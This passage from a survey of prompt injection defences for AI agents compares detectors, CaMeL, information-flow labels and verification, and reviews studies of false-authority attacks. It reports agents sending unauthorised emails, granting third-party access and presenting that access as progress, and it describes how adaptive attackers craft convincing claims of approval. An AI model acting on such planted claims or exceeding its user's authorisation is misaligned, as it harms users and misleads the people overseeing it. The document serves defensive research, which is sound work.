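A detector is meant to stop the attack from reaching the model, which remains as easy to confuse as before. Most detectors are small classifiers trained on examples of injections. PromptArmor instead prompts a language model to find the injected instructions and remove them, leaving the rest of the document intact.

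PIGuard's developers trained it to avoid false alarms and tested it on harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks. The agent it protected still completed only 10% of the AgentDyn tasks. Those tasks contain real instructions that the agent needs, and PIGuard often mistook these instructions for attacks. PromptGuard 2 had little effect on task completion until there was an attack. Then the agent completed about a third as many tasks, because the software discards the whole tool result, including whatever the agent needed from it.

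Losses on that scale can be avoided. *CT0* (2026) reports an AgentDojo test in which one guard model cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With a different guard, only 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. A fixed list of text patterns stopped every attack, but the number of tasks the agent finished under attack fell from 42 to 18 out of 64. The test used only two fixed attacks, so it is better evidence of how many tasks are lost with each guard than of how well each guard protects.

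Other detectors read the model's internal state. Hung and colleagues' Attention Tracker watches for attention moving away from the original instruction. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, use a similar signal to ask both whether the input contains an injection and whether this model would obey it. For each attention head they compute

ρ = S_I / (S_I + S_D + ε)

where S_I is the attention that the last token of the input gives to the instruction, S_D is the attention it gives to the data, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means that the head attends mostly to the instruction. One simple classifier uses these ratios to detect an injection and another uses them to predict a breach, and BASIS refuses the input only if both say yes. On six open models it detected injections almost perfectly and refused far fewer inputs that the model would have handled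 safely anyway.

This is a sensible response to the false-alarm problem, and it fits Gupta and Tembey's finding that a shift in attention is more closely associated with an attack's success than with its presence. BASIS requires access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a model from a vendor cannot add it. When BASIS predicts a breach, it rejects the whole input, so the clerk gets no summary.

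Detectors also miss some attacks, and an attacker can search for the ones they miss. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that catching 99% of attacks is not enough, because "in application security 99% is a failing grade".

### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

A developer can instead assume that some attacks will fool the model, and design the system to limit what those attacks can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the general rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

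CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. It uses two language models, an idea Willison proposed two years earlier. The planning model sees only the user's request, and the reading model handles untrusted content but has no tools. Suppose the clerk asks for a summary of the invoice with the total and the due date.

1. The planning model writes a short program from the clerk's request. The program opens the attachment, passes it to the reading model, and displays the answer.
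2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and opens the invoice.
3. The reading model extracts the supplier's name, the total and the due date in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter stores these values with tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
5. Before every tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.
6. The clerk sees the summary.

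The planning model never receives the invoice or the values taken from it. The program contains no step that sends an email or makes a payment, and nothing written in the invoice can add one. The reading model does receive the stranger's sentence, but it can only fill in three fields.

One of those fields is the total, though. If the order was for €4,900 and the summary gives €9,400, either because the invoice has a false figure or because injected text caused the reading model to return the wrong one, CaMeL will display €9,400. Every step was in the plan, and no policy can detect the error.

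The tags matter more if the clerk asks the assistant to pay the invoice. With two separate models but no tags, a false account number in the invoice could redirect the money. Willison credits the DeepMind researchers with finding this gap in his design. The tags record that the account number came from the invoice, so the policy can block the payment or require the clerk to confirm it. If the program takes the number from the firm's own supplier records, the payment can go ahead.

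The amount is more awkward, because it has to come from the invoice. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give this example of a strict rule:

AG( send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and a value is tainted if it derives from an untrusted source. The rule forbids the agent from ever sending money if the recipient or the amount is tainted. An assistant under this rule could never pay an invoice on its own. If the rule covered only the recipient, the assistant could pay the right supplier the wrong amount.

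CaMeL thus stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. Such text can still affect the values in those actions, except where someone has written a policy to restrict it. Both models remain as open to confusion as before, so a perfect score for CaMeL would not show that language models have become better at telling data from instructions.

Tests of CaMeL often find that no attack succeeds, but they differ on how well it still performs ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original results as showing that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies switched on. Another system with similar policies also completed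 fewer tasks, falling from 15 to 8 out of 21 on the messaging part of AgentDojo.

Part of the disagreement may come from the setup. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any, so the developer must document each output format in advance, which is a modest, one-time job. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions omit these formats and that the original researchers had added them.

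The underlying cause of the zero score on AgentDyn is that a plan fixed in advance cannot use an instruction the agent discovers later. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so that benchmark hardly measures this limitation.

A planner can prepare for more possibilities by writing branches into its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to agents that work through a graphical interface. The plans averaged about 40 branches and 213 lines of code, compared with about 4 branches and 52 lines for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The best versions kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. An injection could not add actions, but a false reading of the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch. Policies help little there, because a click may log the user in or delete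 a file, depending on where it lands.

CaMeL also checks its policies only when it reaches each tool call, so a plan can fail at its last step, wasting the earlier work. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before it runs and tell the planner which path breaks a rule, so it can try again. Their check covers more paths than the program can take, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Labels, permissions and approval

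An agent does not have to fix its whole plan in advance to benefit from tracking data. Information-flow control puts two labels on every value, one for whether it is trustworthy and one for who may read it. If the agent computes c from a and b, then

trusted(c) = trusted(a) and trusted(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read both inputs may read the result. FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes, applies such labels while the agent chooses one action at a time. In a simple version, opening the invoice would make the whole conversation untrusted, and the assistant might be unable to send any email for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by keeping the invoice in a variable that the planner can pass to a tool without reading. If the planner does need something from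 the variable, it can ask for an answer in a restricted format. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) stresses that the policies are deterministic, so the same labels always give the same decision.

The policies have to allow exceptions, or ordinary work becomes impossible. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes between approving an action and endorsing data. The clerk could approve each payment and email separately, or endorse the invoice once and let the assistant act on it. The paper's system also gives the planner the policies so it can avoid needless violations. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, a system that allows endorsement completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies, and completed fewer when the researchers removed endorsement. Allowing endorsement caused a small, measured loss of security.

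Endorsement assumes that the person can judge the data. A clerk who endorses the visible invoice also endorses any text hidden in the file.

Least privilege, an older principle, holds that each program should have only the permissions it needs. It addresses the confused-deputy problem directly by limiting what the deputy can do. However, it is hard to know in advance what an agent will need. Tool Filter chooses the tools at the start, and it often blocked ones that AgentDyn tasks required later. Progent can update its rules during a run, and it completed 59 of 97 AgentDojo tasks in *SecureClaw*'s comparison. On AgentDyn, where an average task has 33 tools and takes 7 steps, Progent's mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

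*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests this kind of defence by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the injection had already succeeded, and checking whether the software outside the model blocks it. This test suits the defence because the result depends mainly on the permissions and hardly at all on how well the model resists injection. The protection reduced the agent's usefulness by 8.6 percentage points.

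When no rule can settle whether an action is legitimate, the software can ask the user. The DeepMind researchers warn that people who face constant requests for approval may start agreeing to everything. Willison says he has trouble thinking through security policies despite two decades in the field.

Holding actions back also interrupts the agent. *Kairos* (2026) enforces its rules at the boundary between the agent and the outside world, where it can hold an action before it takes effect. On open-ended tasks without attacks, it barely changed the agent's success rate (51.7%, compared with 53.3% undefended), but under attack it lowered the rate from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their success rate, and those with two or more kept 62%.

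### What defences do when context matters

AgentPI, Wang and colleagues' benchmark for context-dependent tasks, has five kinds of task, each with a matching attack. The table illustrates them with invoice examples and gives the results for Progent and for Melon, which tests whether outside text has affected the agent's choice of action.

| Kind of task | Invoice version | What the attack alters | Attack success rate |
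|---|---|---|---|
| The user names a tool | "File this with the archive tool." | Which tool the agent calls | Near zero |
| The agent fills in a value | "Pay the amount shown." | The value | Still high |
| The agent checks a condition | "Pay if the goods have arrived." | The apparent facts | Still high |
| The agent calculates | "Pay the smallest of these three." | The comparison | Still high |
| The user delegates authority | "Do what the supplier asks for." | What the delegated instructions include | Near zero |

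Both defences can detect a forbidden action, but they did much worse when the action was permitted and only the reason for it, or a value in it, was false. For example, paying an invoice is normal if the goods have arrived, but checking the payment alone does not show whether they have.

In February 2026 Wang and colleagues reported results for four defences that change the prompt and four, including Progent and Melon, that control the agent's actions. They judged each defence on trustworthiness (security, plus the ability to explain a decision), usefulness and speed, and none did well on all three. The prompt defences kept the agent useful and added little or no time, but gave negligible protection. With Task Shield, which asks another model whether each action serves the user's request, the agent took 3.1 times as long as it did with no defence. With Melon, it took 1.9 times as long and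 used twice as many input tokens.

Progent took only 79% of the undefended agent's time because it stopped many tasks early. With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of tasks even without an attack, so some of its resistance to attacks on delegated tasks probably came from not doing those tasks.

All eight tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. But the pattern is probably not specific to that model. Li and colleagues found the same trade-off with larger models and different tasks. Wang and colleagues judged from the designs of 41 published defences that 34 could not support context-dependent tasks. Most of these designs treat the user's prompt as the only legitimate source of decisions. This removes the third cause of prompt injection, an agent's reliance on what it reads, by ruling out the tasks that require that reliance.

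### Combining defences

Since each family leaves something different, developers can use several together. If defence A misses some attacks and defence B checks what gets through, the chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If two defences each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Two detectors trained on similar examples may well have the same blind spots. A trained model and a limit on outgoing email are less likely to, because they work in different ways. An extra layer can also help but still not be enough, as happened with Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6 in the test with a graphical interface.

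The best reason to combine defences is that any single design leaves some attacks out of scope, however well it is built. For example, limits on untrusted sources do not cover an instruction that the assistant reads back from its memory as trusted text. Chang and colleagues, who classified injections along nine dimensions, recommend listing the kinds of attack an application faces and choosing defences to match, since an assistant with a long-term memory needs protection that a simple summariser does not.

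Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with CaMeL or FIDES. In the invoice example, CaMeL would prevent instructions in the invoice from adding a payment, and ASIDE would make the model that reads the invoice less likely to follow an instruction to misreport the total.

Wrongly blocked tasks add up across layers too. If three layers each block 10% of legitimate tasks, independently of one another, the agent completes about 73% of the tasks it otherwise would. More layers also mean more policies to maintain and more approval requests.

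Some errors get past every layer described here. If the supplier writes €9,400 on an invoice that should be for €4,900, there is no instruction for a model to rank, rotate or detect, and the summary will be faithful to the document. The firm can catch the error only by comparing the invoice with its own record of the order.

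## Can an attack work without looking like an instruction?

A supplier can make a firm pay too much by printing the wrong total on an invoice, without giving the clerk's assistant any instruction. The supplier could also get a copy sent to an outside address by writing that the clerk has already approved it. In experiments published in 2026, false claims of approval led some agents to act. But some of the agents also acted without permission when nobody had lied to them, so the attack explains only part of the failure.

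### Three kinds of semantic evasion

Semantic evasion means getting past defences through what a text means or claims, without wording that marks it as an attack. Researchers have studied three quite different forms of it.

| What the attacker writes | In the clerk's invoice | Would perfect instruction-data separation stop it? | What a defence needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reworded command | A polite request for a copy, in ordinary business language | Yes | Whether the text contains a request |
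| A request that fits the task | Sending a copy appears among the steps for processing the invoice | Not if the clerk told the assistant to follow those steps | What the clerk authorised |
| A false claim | A statement that the clerk has approved the copy | No, because the claim is information | Whether the claim is true |

Rewording an attack works against filters that have learned what attacks usually look like. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) deleted the loud call for attention that opened one set of test injections, because models trained for alignment were using it to recognise the attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a released detector let through almost every injected tool output when its threshold was set to keep false alarms rare. On BIPIA, a different collection of attacks, the detector PIGuard caught nearly every injection at the same false-alarm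 rate. A good score on one collection may therefore show only that the detector has learned that collection's style.

Plain wording may make an attack less effective, though. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the same commands in several styles. They succeeded 25% of the time when worded neutrally, 60% when worded with authority and 75% when they gave the model a new role. With 20 trials per style, neither the neutral nor the new-role wording differed significantly from the authority wording, but the results suggest that the phrases that trigger a filter may also help an attack succeed.

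Requests that fit the task are harder to filter because they resemble the material the agent is supposed to use. *Mind the Web* (2025) calls them task-aligned injections and describes them as text that looks like a helpful suggestion or a refinement of the user's own goal. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) tested them by altering a web agent's stored plan, which takes more access than writing on a web page. When the user had asked for an opinion, task-aligned injections succeeded 94.7% of the time and unrelated ones 70.7%. When the user had asked for a fact, the rates were 18.7% and 0%. A factual question probably leaves the agent less room to treat the attacker's addition as part of the answer.

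*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) gives a clear example. A user asked a browser agent to summarise a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access review as something holding up the work. The agent opened the review, approved a third party's access to the user's account, and reported this as progress. In a second scenario, the agent registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs without a defence, across both scenarios. When the page carried a harmless note instead, no agent attempted the action in 92 runs, which shows that the original note caused it. However, Hossen tested only one note per scenario, and each was direct and visible. In a smaller test on different pages, a less direct note in small print worked on Claude Haiku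 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs.

*AlignSentinel* (2026) proposes a detector that sorts text into instructions that fit the task, instructions that don't, and text with no instruction. This is better than only checking whether an instruction is present, but the detector would still have to classify whether clearing an access review is part of writing a summary.

### Contextual integrity

To judge whether an approval is false, an agent has to consider who is asking for what, and on whose authority. Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, contextual integrity, offers a way to break that judgement down. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. A patient may share a diagnosis with a doctor in confidence, but the doctor would break the norms of medicine by passing it to the patient's employer.

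Each norm specifies a sender, a receiver, a subject, a type of information and the terms of transmission, such as consent or a legal duty. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026, revised November 2026) applies the theory to agents' actions. It treats an action as a flow from whoever asked for it, through the agent, to whoever it affects.

| Part of the norm | Question about the action | The copy of the invoice |
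|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who asked for it? | The supplier |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | Whoever reads mail at the outside address |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved? | The firm's, and those of anyone the invoice names |
| Type | What is the agent disclosing or doing? | Emailing a financial document |
| Terms of transmission | What authorises it? | Nothing, since the clerk asked only for a summary |

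After answering these questions, the agent must still decide whether the action is legitimate. Nissenbaum allows that a new practice may be acceptable even if it breaks a norm, depending on the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. The agent therefore has to check whether the action serves the user and protects other people.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that many familiar attacks give a false answer to one of the five questions, one that would make the action appropriate if it were true. A fake role marker gives a false sender. An order to ignore earlier instructions gives false terms of transmission. An invented approval does the same without containing an order. On this view, teaching models to resist commands removes one way of misleading them about authority but leaves others open.

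The theory helps sort failures, but it doesn't supply the norms. Someone still has to decide whether an assistant may acknowledge a contract without being asked, and reasonable people could disagree. The theory also fits less well for actions such as deleting a file, where nobody receives any information.

### 4,200 pairs of emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails about topics like contracts, expenses and meetings. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. In one email, the clause claimed authority, for instance by saying that company policy had already cleared the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgments. In the other, it said that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email used the wording of familiar injections, and both mentioned the assistant so that the word "assistant" alone would not distinguish them.

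The researchers first ran all 8,400 emails through Meta's detectors Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 to see whether emails that claimed authority scored higher. The chance that such an email outscored a neutral one (the AUROC) was 0.43 for Prompt Guard and 0.59 for Prompt Guard 2. Guessing would give 0.5.

The test shows that these two products hardly respond to claims of authority, but their scores are weak evidence of what detectors could do. The detectors saw only the email and, as with the clerk's invoice, you can't tell from the text alone what the user authorised or whether a claimed approval is real. The rules for writing the emails also banned the phrases that such detectors learn to look for. A detector that could also see the user's request might do better.

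A second test used an agent that could send email. Each email was paired with one of two user requests. One asked only for reading, such as a summary of pending legal mail, so the agent should never have sent anything. The other asked for replies, so the agent should nearly always have sent one. The table shows how often it sent an email.

| Model | Reading only, neutral email | Reading only, email claiming authority | Replies requested, neutral email | Replies requested, email claiming authority |
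|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The false approval raised Llama's rate of unauthorised replies by only about four percentage points, and SecAlign's by about three. Llama would still have sent more than nine tenths of its unauthorised replies without any false approvals. The larger failure in this experiment was therefore that the models often treated a request to read the mail as permission to answer it.

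Two features of the setup probably made that failure more common. First, the supposedly neutral email invited the assistant to reply. The experiment had no version without an invitation, so it cannot show how often the models would have replied unprompted. Second, the system prompt told the agent to act autonomously and to send email directly when appropriate, without writing a draft or asking the user. It defined "appropriate" partly by common norms of communication, but the instructions for writing the emails describe an assistant that may do only what the user has explicitly asked. Under the system prompt's looser rules, confirming receipt of a contract looks more like a debatable decision than a clear breach. An agent that could have asked the user might have done so.

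SecAlign, which Meta trained to resist injected commands, sent unauthorised replies about 35 points more often than the Llama model it came from. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training suppressed responses to obvious attack patterns, or was based on the assumption that outside text should never lead to action, which conflicts with a system prompt that sometimes permits it. The training may also have made the model readier to use tools in general, since SecAlign completed far more of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks than the unmodified Llama. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right, but it does show that a model trained to resist injected commands can be worse at judging what its user has authorised.

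Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 human-written injections from the LLMail-Inject competition. In that test, the user had asked the agent to flag suspicious content, which may have made it more cautious. Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%, so a firm relying on these warnings would have learned of fewer attacks after the safety training.

### Convincing claims and unclear permissions

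The false claims themselves mattered far more against a more capable model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both attacker and target in 150 of the email scenarios in which the user had asked the model only to read. The original fixed emails had succeeded in one of the 150 (0.67%). An attacker that had up to 45 attempts per scenario and could respond to the results succeeded in 96.7%.

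The low rate for the fixed emails shows that not all models judge delegation poorly. Llama had replied to more than half of the emails that claimed authority, while Sonnet 4.6 almost never did until the claims became convincing. In most of the successful attacks, Sonnet mistook a sender's claim about what the user wanted for the user's own words.

Persistence explains only part of the jump. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases, probably because the attacker knew the target's system prompt and had advice on which claims assistants tend to trust. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, with 92.6% succeeding against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4. A defender therefore can't assume they will see many failed attempts before one succeeds.

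The researchers also told the attacker to rely on arguments, such as harm to the user from a delay, and not to invent quotes or agreements. These attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. They worked in 79.0% of cases on GPT-5.2, but the attacker often broke the rule by claiming that the user had agreed, so the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

Two further experiments had no attacker. In one, which covered 100 scenarios, a colleague's message contained two requests. The user had authorised the first, an internal action such as updating a tracker, but not the second, which was to write to an outside contact. GPT-5.2 wrote to the contact in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. In those cases, the models in effect treated permission for one request as permission for both.

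When the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 and to 12% for GPT-5.2. So the models could mostly respect a limit once someone stated it. The 65% measures how GPT-5.2 acted when its instructions didn't mention approval, and reading it as the success rate of an attack would be misleading.

In the other experiment, the user delegated a type of work without saying what was excluded, and a later message asked for something outside that type. Across 300 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. When the agents had first seen some ordinary requests of the permitted kind, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The agents still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they had not simply become reluctant to act. A record of past work can help an agent infer what its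 user wants, but an attacker who could influence that record might mislead the agent.

### Tests by other researchers

No published study appears to have repeated the paired-email experiment, but several have tested its main ideas on other tasks. They all found that false claims can change what a model does, with very large differences between models.

The closest study is *The Follow-Up Effect* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that approve or deny requests such as refunds and insurance claims. The model received written criteria, a sheet of verified facts, and a note from the customer labelled as unverified. Each of 130 test requests lacked one required item, such as a receipt, so the correct decision was to deny it.

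A made-up fact that filled the gap raised wrong approvals by 5.7 to 22.1 percentage points in the four model families tested without reasoning. Arguments, emotional appeals and insults raised them by at most 3.1 points. This fits the idea that a false claim works by changing the apparent facts so that approval seems to follow from the rules. Some models made mistakes even without a false claim, as Llama did with the neutral emails. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrongly approved 14.4% of the requests when the customer's note contained nothing relevant.

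Forged authority had a more uneven effect. With reasoning switched on, Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42.1% of requests that carried a forged approval from a supervisor, compared with 9.5% of those with a neutral note. In every other setting, the forged approval made almost no difference or lowered the rate. GPT-6.1-Sol approved no requests under any condition, but it had an advantage because the researchers had also used it to select the test cases.

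Yao and colleagues also found that the same false claim was more effective as a separate message than as part of the original request. This held in six of seven combinations of model and reasoning mode, with a difference of up to 43.0 points, and a repeat test confirmed it in four. The models may have treated the later message as newer than the records. When a line stated that the records had been rechecked and had not changed, the difference remained significant only for Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning.

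In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let attacking models revise their text for up to 15 rounds across 21 scenarios. No more than 1% of attacks worked in the first round. Within 15 rounds, 7.9% worked against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results point in the same direction as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's, but the rates are far below their 96.7%. *Adaptive Adversaries* used more varied tasks and gave the attacker a third as many attempts, so neither study's success rate represents adaptive attacks in general.

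In one scenario, the model had to decide whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker controlled the paper's author response and could fabricate authority by inventing an update to a reviewer's score. The attack succeeded in 26 of 60 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, one against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus 4.6. A separate test added a paragraph telling models to prefer the main task information over later additions that contradicted it. This cut successful attacks in this scenario from 13 of 45 to zero, but had no effect in a scenario where the attacker wanted a password, so the paragraph seems to have corrected one kind of mistake rather than made the models more careful overall.

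If models kept perfect track of sources, a claim from an unauthorised source would not influence their decisions. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* by keeping a statement and its position fixed and changing only the label on its source. When the statement pointed to a wrong action, it reduced the models' support for the right action by 2.08 on the researchers' scale with a trusted label and by 1.10 with an untrusted one. The untrusted statement therefore still had about half the effect of the trusted one. Changing the label changed the models' chosen action in only 5.4% of these cases.

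### Prompt injection or ordinary fraud?

A human clerk could also fall for an invented approval. In business email compromise, a common fraud, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a payment made. If an AI assistant makes the same mistake, the cause may have nothing to do with language models.

OpenAI has moved towards treating prompt injection and social engineering together. It had already compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering in a blog post reported by Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. In its example, an email claiming that the assistant was fully authorised to process employee data worked in half of the tests. OpenAI argues that catching such an email is as hard for a filter as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

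OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps refunds and flags suspicious messages instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. OpenAI's products similarly check whether an assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, and if so, they block the transfer or ask the user.

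The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading. One important difference is that a worker rarely mistakes a customer's letter for a memo from the employer, but a language model can, because it receives both as one sequence of tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls the attack a type of social engineering, but also describes a third party inserting malicious instructions.

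Other researchers draw the boundary in different places. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, count some false data as indirect prompt injection. They divide what an agent reads into trusted data T, such as the sender's address that a mail system records, and untrusted data U, such as the body of the email. The attacker adds x to U. In an ordinary injection, the model behaves roughly as if x belonged to the instructions I:

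LLM(I, T, U + x) ≈ LLM(I + x, T, U)

In what they call agent data injection, it behaves as if x belonged to the trusted data:

LLM(I, T, U + x) ≈ LLM(I, T + x, U)

For example, part of an email's body might pass for a separate email from a colleague. Defences that let through between 0.0% and 0.7% of ordinary injections let through up to 50.0% of these attacks. This is strong evidence that separating instructions from data is not enough when some of the data deserves more trust than the rest. But these attacks imitate the format of trusted data, which makes them more visible than a plain lie. In PIAtlas they would count as structural spoofing.

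*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the failure as outside text influencing an agent "as though it carried instruction authority". This is a workable way to separate prompt injection from ordinary fraud. If the assistant treats the supplier's words as the clerk's decision, it has confused who has authority, so the attack is prompt injection even if it contains no command. If the assistant knows the words are the supplier's and believes them anyway, the attack is ordinary fraud. A false total on the invoice is also fraud, because the clerk wanted the assistant to read the total.

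The experiments contain examples of both mistakes. After a successful attack, Sonnet 4.6 described the permission as something the user had "explicitly stated", though the words were the attacker's. In Yao and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 5.5 approved an insurance claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt", when the customer had only said so. Haiku correctly attributed the statement to the customer but treated it as proof. But a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its decision, so it will often be hard to tell which mistake occurred.

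The distinction affects both testing and the choice of remedy. A benchmark that counted only commands as prompt injection would miss Sonnet 4.6's failure, but one that counted every false statement would penalize models for errors that no reader of the document could have avoided.

### What verification would change

Verified identity would help most when an attacker pretends to be someone else. If the software recorded who wrote each message and kept that record where message text couldn't imitate it, a forged note from the clerk would have no more authority than the rest of the invoice. In demonstrations by Choi and colleagues, a record alone wasn't enough. Coding agents ran malicious commands because a comment on a software project appeared to come from one of its maintainers, although the platform had recorded who posted it.

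Knowing who sent a message doesn't prove that it's true. A genuine supplier can lie about an approval, and a criminal may have taken over a genuine account. So the firm has to verify the approval itself, for instance by having its software look for a record that the clerk created. Yao and colleagues recommend the same for evidence such as a receipt, which should go on the sheet of verified facts only after a system has confirmed it.

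Hossen tested a check of this kind. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the user's task authorised, such as access for a named client to a named account, and it rejected any request outside that list. In all 70 attack runs, the agents followed the injected note and requested access, but the service rejected the request. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had authorised it. Putting the same policy in Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt was much less reliable, and 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 had succeeded on pages where labels marked the untrusted text, but real attackers would not provide those labels.

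The perfect score depends on a correct list of permissions, which simple rules in Hossen's test extracted from tasks written in a few known forms. A user who asked the agent to "complete any pending setup tasks" authorised nothing specific, so the service would have rejected a legitimate address as well as a malicious one. The user would have to restate the request and name the address.

Telling the model to be suspicious is easier but less precise. Yao and colleagues told the model that everything the customer wrote was unverified. When the customer made the claim after a denial, this cut wrong approvals to 5.2% or less in three of the four model families. But Claude Haiku 5.5 also began to reject some requests that the verified facts supported. Without reasoning, its approval rate for those requests fell from 86.2% to 76.7%.

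Claims also have to stay marked as verified or unverified. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) reports that ordinary summarisers drop the warning that an approval is unconfirmed, and that models that had heeded the warning then approve more risky actions. The paper treats this as separate from prompt injection because nobody has inserted anything harmful. It recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, much as Zhan and colleagues labelled each memory with its authority.

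When no official record exists, an agent can compare a claim with other documents. In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent received a settings change from a trusted colleague's address, found that five other files contradicted it, and flagged it as likely business email compromise. The check failed in a later test, after the attacker had planted a false value in several sources that the agent consulted. Comparing documents helps only if the attacker can't alter all of them.

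Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification can remove the ambiguity they describe, though they expect that some claims will remain impossible to check. Verification also can't make a decision that the user has left open. GPT-5.2 wrote to outside contacts in 65% of scenarios, where there was no false claim to check and the remedy was for the user to state the limit.

Users can also undo the protection. In 49 of the 53 runs where Hossen's service refused to grant access, the agent's final summary listed approving the request as a next step. If the user followed that advice, the service would receive a genuine approval from the account holder.

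## Is prompt injection unsolvable in principle?

Nobody has proved that prompt injection is unsolvable in general. Researchers have proved that some kinds of defence can never be perfect, and that an agent can't always act correctly if a true claim and a false one look the same to it. Attacks could still become rare, or do little damage when they succeed. Most official statements on the subject also leave those possibilities open.

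### What agencies, companies and researchers have said

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre set out its view in December 2025, when David C wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He presents this as likely rather than certain. He advises developers to reduce both the chance and the impact of an attack, and to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

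Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams. But OpenAI was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly can materially reduce the real-world risk. It had trained a language model to attack its own browser agent. The attacking model could test a text in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the text. One of its emails made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks the model had found, but the post gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how much this helped.

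In March 2026, OpenAI added that it expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, though using such a model won't always be feasible or affordable.

Anthropic said in November 2025 that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem" and that no browser agent was immune. Its stated aim is for agents to handle high-value tasks "without significant prompt injection risk", which allows for some risk. In a March 2026 submission to NIST, Anthropic wrote that an agent has "no reliable way" to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden in it. A month later, Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) described several layers of safeguards and said that even together they "are not a guarantee".

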